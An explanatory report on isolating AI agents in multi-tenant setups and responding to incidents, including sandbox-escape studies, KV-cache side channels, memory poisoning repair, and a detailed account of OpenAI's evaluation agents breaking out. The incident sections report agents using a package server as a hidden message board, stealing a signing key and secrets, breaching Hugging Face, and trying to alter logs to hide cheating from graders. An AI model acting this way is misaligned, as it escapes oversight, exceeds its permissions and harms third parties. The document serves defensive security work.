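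A stronger sandbox can also make an agent harder to use, and people tend to switch off a sandbox that gets in their way. *SideKernel* (2026) tested five microVM sandboxes for coding agents on Apple computers against 23 tasks a developer might want to do. Two, including SideKernel itself, passed 19 tests, and the other three passed 12. The paper warns against generalizing from these results, partly because the products have different purposes.

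### Whether untrusted code needs its own kernel

Wang and Zheng make a good case for staying on one kernel. A coding agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so a delay of a few hundred milliseconds on each one is annoying. Sandlock adds about five milliseconds and doesn't need root. It can also give each stage of a task different limits, so the stage that reads private files has no network access.

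But Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws, side channels and deliberate exhaustion of kernel resources from the attacks Sandlock is meant to withstand. That seems reasonable on a developer's own laptop, though these are among the main attacks to worry about on a server with hostile customers.

Podala Narasimha argues that agents running generated code need more than a standard container, because a single kernel flaw is enough to let code escape. The best evidence on whether AI models can escape containers is *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of Oxford and AISI. The researchers put models in containers and told them to escape and read a file outside. In each of the 18 tasks, they planted a known weakness, such as an unsafe setting or an old kernel flaw. Each container ran inside a virtual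 machine so that a model that escaped could not reach real systems.

In the first round, the larger models reliably escaped through common configuration mistakes, often for about a dollar a run, but no model solved any task in the two hardest grades. The researchers then tested newer models with 40 times the token budget. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts.

The study by Marchand and colleagues isn't evidence that models can escape every container. Correct settings and timely patching would have removed all the planted weaknesses, and nobody was watching for attacks. The study also didn't test gVisor or escapes from virtual machines, so it doesn't directly compare either with containers. Supporters of containers can fairly say that it shows why good configuration matters.

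The configuration has to be right on every host, and patches have to be installed before an attacker exploits the flaws they fix. Patches can't help with a flaw nobody has reported. In July, one of the escapes by OpenAI's agents used a kernel flaw, and the company has since moved high-risk code to virtual machines. Marchand and colleagues cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as recommending hypervisor isolation as a minimum, with containers inside it to remove further privileges.

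Failed escapes can also do damage. All 14 of Mythos Preview's unsuccessful runs ended with the sandbox unresponsive because the model had broken it during its attempts. Some crashes in the study took down the entire virtual machine. On a server where customers share a kernel, a crash like that would stop every customer's agents.

A separate kernel therefore seems worth the overhead when agents have hostile owners, and usually unnecessary when one person owns them all. The two methods also work well together. DeepSeek runs containers inside virtual machines, with file and network restrictions for each sandbox, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). All of these sandboxes belong to DeepSeek, so an agent that escaped one would first reach more of the company's own work. A hosting company could adapt the design by giving each customer a virtual machine and running that customer's agents in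 containers inside it.

### What agents share above the operating system

None of these barriers helps if two agents use the same account on another system. A hosting company might, for example, let all its customers' agents query one database with one credential, and have each agent supply its customer's number with every request. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) tested this design by giving agents a plausible reason to read another customer's data. The agents tried to read it in 26 of 41 trials, and the database answered every time. The requests looked normal because the credential was valid and the query was well formed.

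Removing the customer number from the request makes such a query impossible to express. The database instead takes the customer's identity from a credential that the agent can't alter. Keeping the credential out of the agent's control is essential. In the same study, twelve agents got around the restricted requests because they could write to the setting that defined which customer they served.

Data leaks between agents, or between successive users, when they share a workspace. Once an operator turns on sandboxing, OpenClaw gives each agent its own sandbox by default. It can instead create one for each session or put everything in a single shared sandbox. OpenClaw's documentation warns that sandbox folders can collect copies of the files an agent reads, so an operator should treat them as private data. Podala Narasimha recommends a new sandbox for each session, because one that persists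 across users lets content from one session affect the next. Kubernetes can keep a pool of sandboxes ready so that using a new one each time doesn't slow agents down.

Package caches save every agent from downloading the same software. They are hard to do without because agents don't know in advance what they will need. In 30.8% of the sessions that *Readie* examined, the agent imported new packages after its first turn. If agents can write to the cache, one agent can replace a package that another will run, or leave notes there, as OpenAI's agents did on their package server. A read-only set of approved packages prevents both. If the cache fetches missing packages on request, an agent can still learn a little about what others have used, because packages already in the cache arrive faster.

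Memory stores often keep all customers' notes in one database. Mem0 does this and adds a filter for the user's identity to each search, according to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026). This works as long as every search includes the right filter. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a shared memory service with 164 requests for records that the requesting agent shouldn't have been able to see. Searching by meaning returned such records 43.9% of the time. No records leaked between separate fleets of agents in 80 attempts, although the true leak rate could still be as high as about 4%. A separate database for each customer avoids relying on filters but costs more to run.

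Shared logs can break the isolation between agents. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) describes a company system with a separate container for each tenant. The system blocked 92% of 55 attacks on database credentials and shared logs. The remaining risk, according to the paper, comes from misconfigured credentials and monitoring.

An agent that controls a browser can use every account signed in to that browser profile, so two agents that use the same profile share all of its accounts. OpenClaw provides a dedicated profile for the agent, and its developers suggest turning off password managers and synchronization in it.

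Most of these risks arise in the message gateway. By default, OpenClaw puts all direct messages into one session so that its owner can continue the same conversation in different apps. With two users, each could ask the agent what the other had said. A setting gives each sender a separate session, and the setup program selects it unless the operator has chosen otherwise. But anyone with the gateway's shared token has full operator rights over its web interfaces, even if their request specifies fewer. Plugins run inside the gateway's process, so a plugin installed for one customer can reach other customers' data. The developers don't consider it a flaw when one authenticated operator reads another's chat history.

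### What response times reveal about other people's prompts

The agents may also share a model server. The server has to process the whole prompt before the model starts to answer, which takes time when the prompt is long. Many prompts begin with the same text; for example, an agent sends much the same instructions with every request. The server can store its intermediate results, known as the KV cache, and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way.

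Reuse makes the answer start sooner, and a customer can measure that. An unusually quick start probably means that somebody recently sent the same opening text. An attacker can use this to test guesses about another customer's prompt without breaking into anything. This is a side channel, a leak through a measurable effect of the system's work rather than through its output.

Only a match from the start of the prompt counts, so an attacker who doesn't know the first part learns little about the rest. But agents are more exposed than this suggests, because many customers use the same published software and anyone can look up its standard instructions. The attacker may then know the whole prompt except for a private part, such as a customer's name or a note from the agent's memory.

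Wu and colleagues demonstrated such an attack, PromptPeek, in 2025. According to *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), they recovered large portions of other users' queries. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) simulates the effect with responses that start after 5 milliseconds when the text is in the cache and after 50 when it isn't. On a real server, the difference may be much harder to detect. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that the difference depends on the length of the shared text, the model's size, the hardware and the server's load, and criticizes earlier studies for treating all such leaks as equally exploitable.

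Giving each customer a separate cache closes this channel, but customers then lose the benefit of each other's requests. Suppose 20 customers use the same agent software, and each sends 50 requests that begin with the same instructions. With the simulated times, and if nothing drops out of the cache, the total wait is

Shared cache: 1 × 50 + 999 × 5 = 5,045 milliseconds

Separate caches: 20 × 50 + 980 × 5 = 5,900 milliseconds

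This is only 17% more. But if each customer sends only two requests, the total wait rises from 245 milliseconds with a shared cache to 1,100 with separate ones, about four and a half times as long. Separate caches therefore slow down a service with many occasional customers far more than one with busy customers. They also require the server to store 20 copies of the same results.

*Mirage* (2026) describes keeping a shared cache and disguising response times only after the server detects a pattern of probing. This preserves most of the savings, but unlike separate caches, it relies on recognizing the attacker. A service could also share only the standard instructions, which contain nothing private, and keep everything after them in each customer's own cache. For agents that handle confidential records, I would choose either of these options only if separate caches proved too slow.

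### Two customers on one server

Suppose an IT contractor runs OpenClaw for two rival estate agencies, Alder and Birch, on one rented server. At first, both agencies message the same agent. Birch's dishonest owner, or an attacker who has hijacked Birch's agent, wants Alder's client list.

| Separation added | What it closes | What Birch can still use |
|---|---|---|
| A session for each sender | Alder's messages no longer appear in Birch's conversation | The agent's tools, which can open Alder's files |
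| An agent and a sandbox for each agency | Birch's sandboxed tools can't open Alder's workspace | The gateway, which holds both agencies' tokens and transcripts |
| A gateway and credentials for each agency | Birch's gateway token doesn't control Alder's agent | The common operating-system account, which can read both gateways' files |
| An operating-system account for each gateway | File permissions protect Alder's tokens, transcripts and memory | Local ports, temporary files and the kernel |
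| A container for each gateway | Each agency has its own local ports and temporary files | The kernel |
| A microVM for each gateway | A flaw in Birch's kernel no longer exposes Alder | The hypervisor and the processor |
| A machine for each agency | Alder and Birch no longer share hardware | Any model account, cache or administrator they have in common |

The sandboxes in the second row help only if the contractor turns them on and doesn't let either agent use OpenClaw's option for running commands outside them.

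Separate operating-system accounts, which OpenClaw's developers recommend, leave some gaps. Each gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, but Birch's agent runs on the same machine as Alder's gateway and can reach its port. The agent would still need Alder's token, which is the main protection because OpenClaw automatically approves new devices that connect locally. The gateway can also accept logins without a token through Tailscale, a private-network service. The developers advise turning this off if untrusted code may run on the host.

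OpenClaw also writes its logs to a shared temporary folder by default. These logs can contain web addresses and summaries of what the tools did, so the contractor should give each gateway a private log folder.

The steps also don't have to come in this order. If the contractor buys two machines but pays for both agents through one account with a model provider, the agencies may still share a cache. They will also share a spending limit, so Birch could use it up and stop Alder's agent. Separate provider accounts would fix this even if both agents ran on the same server, though the contractor should ask the provider whether it keeps different accounts' caches apart.

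With only two customers, the contractor could skip most of the table and rent two small virtual machines. Each agency would have its own kernel, gateway, ports and files, and the contractor wouldn't have to run a hypervisor. The agents would probably need more than the cheapest size, but the extra rent would likely be less than the cost of the time spent securing one shared server. A company with thousands of customers, most of them idle, has a much better reason to pack microVMs onto its own hardware.

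The contractor can still log in to both machines. An attacker who steals the contractor's key, or hijacks an agent the contractor uses to manage the servers, gets Alder's client list without breaking any of the barriers between the two agencies.

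## Incident response: evidence, containment and recovery

An attacker who steals the contractor's key can enter both agencies' machines, so the contractor needs a plan for incident response, which means finding out what an attacker did, stopping the attack and repairing the damage.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes three tasks in the third revision of its SP 800-61 guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). Containment prevents the incident from expanding. Eradication removes what the attacker left behind and closes the way in, for example by deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and fixing exploited flaws. Recovery returns systems to normal operation and confirms that they work properly.

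For the housing charity, containment means stopping the hijacked agent from emailing more invoices. Eradication means deleting the false note about where to send payments and removing the hostile invoice from the shared folder. Recovery means correcting the supplier's bank details and restarting the agent. If the charity restarts the agent before deleting the note, the next payment may go to the attacker too.

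The tasks overlap in practice. Nelson and colleagues list password changes under recovery, but a copied token works until somebody cancels it, so the charity should cancel its agent's token during containment. They also leave out detailed procedures because these change too often and vary too much between organizations, so operators have to work out what each task involves for an agent.

### Evidence beyond ordinary logs

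A mail server's log might show that the charity's agent sent 30 attachments to an outsider at 10:14. It wouldn't show whether the bookkeeper asked for this, an invoice contained the instruction, or the agent retrieved a false note. To tell these explanations apart, investigators need five more kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it shows | How investigators can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and retrieved context | What the model had in front of it when it chose the action | It disappears after the request unless the agent's software saves it |
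| Tool calls with their results | What the agent did or tried to do, and what came back | The log keeps the calls but not the replies |
| Memory versions | Which notes the agent could retrieve that day | Later sessions overwrite them |
| Model and configuration versions | Which model, instructions and permissions applied | The provider or the operator updates them |
| Identity behind each act | Which person, agent and credential were involved | Several agents share one credential |

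*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping a record of the actions an agent attempted as well as those it completed, along with the version of each tool. A refused payment, for example, may be the earliest sign that somebody has hijacked the agent. Activity logs can also have gaps. In the paper's example, screenshots from a browsing agent may not show that the agent or its user agreed to a website's data policy in an earlier session.

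OpenClaw already saves much of this. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examined what it leaves on disk and found session files that contain the model's reasoning and record changes of model. It also found a searchable memory database, the main memory file, daily notes and a profile of the user. By comparison, ChatGPT's mobile app left no reasoning on the phone. The weakness of OpenClaw's records is that, on a default install, they belong to the same account that runs the agent's tools.

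Some evidence disappears much faster than the rest. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks nine layers of evidence by how quickly investigators lose them. The model's working state on the graphics processor disappears first, followed by the assembled prompt and any network traffic in progress. Logs, document stores and agent memory last longer, and the model's weights and training data last longest.

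An operator can usually get the fleeting evidence only if it set up recording before the incident, and the durable evidence belongs to the model provider. The charity could show that an invoice contained an instruction and that the email followed it, but it couldn't examine the model to find out whether its training also played a part.

Investigators may also need to look back a long way. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends describing an agent incident as a trajectory, the sequence of steps that led to the harm, because the harmful act may come long after the attack began. It notes that the EU's rules require operators to keep certain AI systems' logs for at least six months, which may be too short for an attack that builds up slowly. The rules also don't specify which details of tool calls, memory writes or delegated tasks the logs must include.

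### Why a rerun may not show what happened

The charity could try to settle the matter by giving the agent the same invoice again. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different actions. Suppose the hidden instruction works one time in ten. The chance that it fails in all of ten reruns is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

So ten harmless reruns would do little to clear the invoice.

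Dehghantanha and Homayoun list other things that may have changed since the incident: the model version, settings, stored documents, the state of the tools and the way the provider routes requests. The provider may have updated or retired the model without telling its customers. An operator who has only the model's name can't confirm that today's model is the one that sent the email.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record linking an observed action to the exact model, configuration and retrieved data behind it. This record would be very useful, but providers would have to supply it, and they found no standard way for investigators to get such evidence from providers. They also describe their investigation process as an untested starting point.

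Reading the saved prompts, tool calls and replies in order is usually better than running the agent again. This replay shows what the agent did, though not always why. If investigators also want to test an explanation, they should rerun the agent in an isolated copy of the system, using the recorded tool replies, because a live rerun could repeat actions such as sending invoices.

### Records the agent can't rewrite

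A replay is only as good as the records, and a hijacked agent can falsify or delete any that its own account owns.

Models can also tamper with logs without an attacker. OpenAI found that the models in its July incident sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the automated graders. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its graders and monitors received. The models described these attempts openly in their written reasoning, so the reasoning is worth saving too.

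The agent's software should therefore send each record to another machine immediately. The agent's credential should allow it to add records but not to read, change or delete them. The services' access logs provide a further check, as do the network and gateway records discussed earlier.

Even a separate monitoring system needs protection from stolen credentials. On July 19, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets from a cloud secret store, including credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the monitoring. But an operator should keep the credentials for its log store away from any secret store its agents might reach.

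Complete records also contain every private document and password the agent handled. The charity might keep the full text for a few months, encrypted with a separate key, and keep a shorter record of tool calls, sources and identities for longer.

### Stop, revoke, disconnect, preserve

With good records in place, responders can contain a hijacked agent in this order:

| Step | What it prevents | What it can cost |
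|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Further actions by the model | The contents of working memory, if responders kill the process |
| Revoke its credentials | Use of copied keys from other machines | Work by other agents that share those keys |
| Cut its connections | Contact with programs the agent left running | A chance to see where the attacker connects from |
| Preserve its state | Loss of files, memory and settings | Storage, and another copy of any secrets |

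Responders stop the agent first because it can do a lot of damage in minutes. They then revoke its keys, since the attacker may have copied them, as in the Sysdig case. Revoking keys may not close open connections or end programs the agent started earlier, so responders also have to block the machine's traffic from outside the machine.

Stopping the agent before collecting evidence seems to conflict with Dehghantanha and Homayoun's rule that investigators should collect the most fleeting evidence first. Pausing the agent's virtual machine largely resolves the conflict, because a paused machine can't act but keeps its memory for copying. If responders can't pause the machine and the agent can move money or delete data, they should generally stop the machine even though they may lose what is in its memory. Prompts and tool calls that the software has already sent elsewhere will survive.

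Two people can revoke keys and block traffic at the same time, and a prepared script can do both within seconds. Nelson and colleagues suggest automating some containment, such as halting an infected container, and writing down who has the authority to disconnect or shut down systems. Without that written authority, whoever is on duty overnight may hesitate to stop another team's system.

Short-lived sandboxes make evidence harder to keep, because destroying one also destroys the files and programs an investigator would want. If the alarm comes 15 minutes after the session ends, the investigator may have nothing left to examine.

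The operator can keep each sandbox's disk for a while, without letting anyone use it again. A company that runs 200 sandboxes a day, each leaving 500 megabytes of files, would need about 700 gigabytes to keep them for a week. Most companies can afford that, but the disks don't include the contents of working memory, and keeping them for a week won't help with an attack discovered two months later.

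Responders can also leave the agent running to watch the attacker. Nelson and colleagues accept that this can produce more evidence, but they warn that the attacker may gain more access or compromise other systems in the meantime, and they advise consulting lawyers first. For most agents, this seems a poor choice because an attacker can use the agent's credentials so quickly.

### OpenAI's response in June and early July

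OpenAI's incident is a good test of these principles because the company published what both its agents and its responders did. Around May 26, more than six weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.

On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a port sweep, a scan of many machines for services that accept connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were also using Artifactory, the package server, as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the evaluation could continue.

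The detector worked, and the investigation correctly identified the source. The mistake was deciding not to stop. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but port sweeps may have looked normal in a test of hacking ability. By then the agents already had administrator access to Artifactory, and they kept using it until the server failed a week later.

On July 5, responders found an unauthorized account, unauthorized repositories and add-ons that could run commands. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They then started a rebuilt server with the known routes closed, and the evaluations resumed on July 7.

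*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarizes a talk in which OpenAI said it deleted the agents' messages at this stage. This fits the August report if OpenAI kept a copy in the preserved storage and removed the messages from the working server.

This would have been a reasonable response if the only problem had been a broken package server. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating, even though responders had identified the board on June 27. They therefore repaired the server without dealing with the agents' behavior.

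Deleting the old messages couldn't remove a habit that OpenAI's new research model may have learned in training. OpenAI had trained the model while the message board and the internet route were available. On July 8, agents running it found another way to leave messages on the rebuilt server.

Nelson and colleagues advise checking other likely targets for signs of an intrusion, as well as the system where responders found it, and fixing the causes before returning a system to use. By that standard, OpenAI restarted its evaluations too early. It would have been safer to keep hacking evaluations paused until somebody had tested the rebuilt server against the same kind of agents.

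### The return on July 19

The agents' later access shows how hard eradication can be. On July 13, agents had broken into the rebuilt server and stolen the signing key it used to mark access tokens as genuine. With this key, an agent could create its own administrator tokens.

Nobody at OpenAI noticed the theft that week. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found the key material, along with code for making tokens, in a part of the server's cache that anyone could read. They used these to regain administrator access. Deleting hidden programs and old accounts would not have kept them out, because they needed neither.

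OpenAI's timeline for that day shows how much happened between the alarm and the first attempt to stop the agents:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 19, 12:03 | Monitoring raises an alarm about unusual use of identities linked to Artifactory |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain root on the machine beneath an Artifactory container |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
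| 17:34 | An agent completes its assigned hacking challenge |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation runs |
| July 20, 00:55 | Responders delete the administrator account |

Responders took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. By then the agents had taken the secrets, and one had finished its task. The new administrator account stayed in place for another seven hours.

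In the first hours of July 20, responders shut down six groups of containers that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories used for messages. They rebuilt machines known to be compromised from clean images and started a full rebuild of the cluster, its database and its storage. They also cut most outgoing traffic and blocked Artifactory. This response was much more thorough than the one on July 5.

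Preserved evidence also led OpenAI to connect its agents to the breach at Hugging Face. On July 17, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face whether the newly announced breach affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had saved from the agents' account at an outside storage service. They reported the credentials to Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also seen the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. If OpenAI had deleted the files without saving them, it might have taken longer to learn that its agents were responsible.

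By July 23, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads using the research model's family and locked the models' weights. On July 29 it found and shut down a saved version that it had missed. Operators who rent a model can't lock its weights, but they can keep an inventory of the agents and sandboxes that use each model so that they don't miss any during a shutdown.

### Replacing keys and rebuilding machines

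Revoking a credential cancels it, while rotating it also replaces it, though responders often use the two words interchangeably. Responders can revoke a credential immediately, but they should wait to issue the new one until the attacker can no longer read the place where it will be stored.

After a signing key is stolen, responders have to replace it and make every service reject tokens signed with the old key. Canceling only the tokens they have found is not enough. Replacing the key also logs out legitimate users, which may explain why teams put it off. Responders should also search separately for long-lived tokens. On July 9, OpenAI's server issued agents access tokens that lasted a year, although later attempts to gain administrator rights failed.

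If an attacker reads a whole secret store, the operator should treat every secret in it as copied. Replacing OpenAI's 956 secrets at ten minutes each would take about 160 hours. The operator can start with the keys that open other secret stores, create accounts or move money, but to identify them it needs an up-to-date list of what each key gives access to.

Hugging Face responded in a similar way, fixing the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilding the compromised machines and replacing the affected credentials. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution. It checked its published packages and container images and found no tampering. It also asked its users to replace their access tokens, because a company can't be sure it has found every stolen credential.

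Rebuilding a machine is safer than cleaning it, since responders may miss a hidden program. But rebuilding from a compromised image brings the attacker back, and Nelson and colleagues advise checking backups for signs of compromise before using them. An agent's workspace needs the same check, because copying an altered skill or memory file onto a clean system will restart the attack.

### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

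OpenAI has since changed when its staff should stop an agent. Monitors read the models' reasoning and tool calls, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. The most serious alerts page a responder at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

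This would probably have changed the outcome on June 27. The responders knew that the activity was real but not how serious it was, and under the new rule that uncertainty would have been a reason to pause instead of a reason to continue.

The rule might not have applied, however, because it covers alerts from the monitors that read reasoning, and the June alert came from a network monitoring tool. OpenAI is separately developing rules on which security signals require escalation and who can decide to pause. On July 19, a pause at 12:33 would have come more than two hours before the agents read the secrets, but responders would first have had to work out which activity to pause, because the alert didn't name the evaluation.

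A low threshold for pausing will also interrupt harmless work. As the arithmetic on false alarms showed, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. OpenAI doesn't say how often its monitors page someone or how many pauses were unnecessary. If many were, staff may start to dismiss alerts too quickly.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI designed this monitoring with knowledge of the incident, so the claim is little evidence of how the monitoring would handle an unfamiliar one. A page also helps only if somebody responds, so OpenAI is working on a system that stops evaluations automatically when nobody does.

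### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

Hugging Face's investigators, unlike the charity's, had too many records. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events from an attacker that worked over a weekend and used many short-lived sandboxes. Its staff used language models to go through the whole log, rebuild the timeline, collect signs of compromise, list the credentials involved and help separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days.

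Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models through their providers' services. The safeguards on those services blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and hostile code, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it without the provider's filters.

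Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Sending a log to an outside provider may expose keys that nobody has revoked yet. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a local model before they need it. A small charity probably can't run one, but it can arrange in advance for an incident-response firm to help.

Hugging Face's disclosure gives no error rate for the models' analysis. A model might invent a link between two events or overlook a stolen key. The logs can also contain prompt injections, because an attacker controls much of their text. A model that reads the logs should therefore have only the tools it needs to search them, and a person should check its main conclusions against the original events.

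The fuller reconstruction also depended on some luck. According to Hugging Face's account, quoted by Schneier on Security, investigators grouped the attack into roughly 6,280 clusters of actions using the agents' own logs, which came from a code sandbox the agents had used. Those logs begin on July 9, two days before a Hugging Face worker first disclosed anything. Most victims can't expect to find an attacker's logs, and even this reconstruction includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

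### A false memory from session 12

Replacing keys and rebuilding machines doesn't repair an agent's memory. Suppose the charity's agent reads Larch Paper's brochure in session 12 and saves the false claim that Larch is the charity's preferred supplier. In session 18, it adds the claim to a supplier list, and in session 25 it writes a procedure for ordering paper from Larch. The memory system records the original note as the source of both. In session 31, the agent condenses a long conversation into a summary that repeats the claim, but the system doesn't record the summary's source.

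The bookkeeper notices the mistake at the start of session 40. The agent has saved ten entries per session, so it has written 280 since session 11. Four of them contain the false claim. Another 19 entries are harmless but also have no recorded source.

| Method | Entries kept from sessions 12–39 | False entries still in use |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the copy saved after session 11 | 0 of 280 | 0 |
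| Delete only the original note | 279 | 3 |
| Delete the note and its recorded descendants | 277 | 1 |
| Also set aside every entry without a recorded source | 257 | 0 |

Restoring the old copy is simple and removes all four false entries, but the charity loses 28 sessions of memory. The agent might then miss a deadline that changed in session 30. Deleting the note and the entries recorded as derived from it keeps nearly all of the memory, but it also leaves the summary in place. The next time the bookkeeper asks for paper, the agent could retrieve the summary and save the false claim again.

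The last method looks best here. The bookkeeper would have to check only 20 entries, and the agent could keep using the other 257. The method is less attractive if most entries have no recorded source, because setting them aside would then be nearly the same as restoring the old copy.

All four methods depend on the charity having found the right starting point. If the agent also saved a false note in session 9, the copy from session 11 contains it. The logs may not help the charity find the starting point. With one session a week, the log of session 12 would be 28 weeks old by session 40, so a charity that kept logs for only six months would already have deleted it.

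Restoring an old copy can also bring back things the operator removed on purpose. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, stresses that a rollback must not increase an agent's authority or widen its scope. If the bookkeeper withdrew the agent's permission to order without approval in session 20, restoring the session 11 copy might give it back.

### Research on memory repair

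Deleting an item's descendants requires a complete record of what was derived from what. *Always-On Agents* explains that memory systems often destroy this record when they condense old notes. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) notes that summaries, cached outputs and learned procedures can stay available after their source is gone, so it withdraws the affected items in a separate step from repairing them. This makes sense because the agent shouldn't be able to use a false procedure while the system works out how to correct it.

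*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes LinEra, which addresses missing links between memory entries and their sources by recording every source that was visible when the agent wrote an entry. If somebody deletes a source, encryption makes the protected contents of all entries recorded as descending from it unreadable, even to an attacker who later copies the store.

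LinEra's rule would catch the summary from session 31 if the false note was in view when the agent wrote it. But the rule can also delete far too much. A false note in OpenClaw's main memory file, for example, would be in view whenever the agent wrote anything. For the charity's agent, the rule could count almost every entry since session 12 as a descendant of the false note, and the charity would then lose about as much as it would by restoring the old copy.

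*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective system, which traces links from a faulty memory to later notes and actions but keeps any entry that a trusted source independently supports. For example, it could keep the supplier list if the charity's register supported the other names on it. The system then reruns only the steps that affect the failed answer.

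In the main test, it corrected 85.3% of failed answers, compared with 77.3% for a method that uses a language model to judge which memories to repair. It kept all the harmless memories and made 41.8% fewer calls to a model. However, the error came back in 26.6% of cases, more often than with the language-model judge. On a second, adapted set of cases, it corrected 68.0% of answers, and 5.9% of errors came back.

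These results are encouraging, but somebody has to identify the faulty memory before the system can start. A corrected answer also isn't enough evidence that the memory is clean. The charity should ask the agent about paper suppliers in several ways, over several sessions, before letting the agent place orders again.

*memorywire* (2026) tested how well seven procedures could recover a memory containing 30 hostile entries. It scored them with the formula

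RC = [2 × E × U ÷ (E + U)] × R

E measures how completely a procedure removes hostile entries, U measures how much useful memory it keeps, and R measures how well it prevents the hostile content from returning. With E = 0.9, U = 0.6 and R = 0.9, the score is 0.72 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65. Doing nothing scores zero because E is zero, and wiping the whole memory scores zero because U is zero.

Deleting every entry from an untrusted source scored best, at 0.64. It removed four of the five kinds of hostile entry, but not the kind mixed with genuine information. A procedure based on filters that look for suspicious text scored only 0.036, which fits their poor record against plausible false facts. Deletion by source relied on labels from memorywire's own format, so independent tests would be useful. This method would also delete most of the charity agent's memory.

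Another approach is to weaken suspicious notes gradually instead of deleting them. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes a system called DREAM that does this while reinforcing notes that appear harmless, and reports a good balance between security and usefulness with low overhead. Gradual weakening might suit doubtful notes about writing style or meeting times, where a wrong deletion would be annoying and a delay does little harm. A note containing a false bank account should be deleted immediately, because a single payment could cause a serious loss.

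Few memory systems offer any of these options yet. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* reviewed, only 27 provided any kind of rollback, all of them from 2025 or later.

None of these repairs can undo what the agent has already done outside its memory. The survey that describes LinEra notes that ChronoMem, which restores whole copies of memory, doesn't cover outside effects in general. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording which later claims and actions each deleted memory affected, along with the steps taken to recover. The charity could use such a record to find every order the agent has placed with Larch since session 12, then cancel the ones that haven't shipped and ask Larch to take back the rest.
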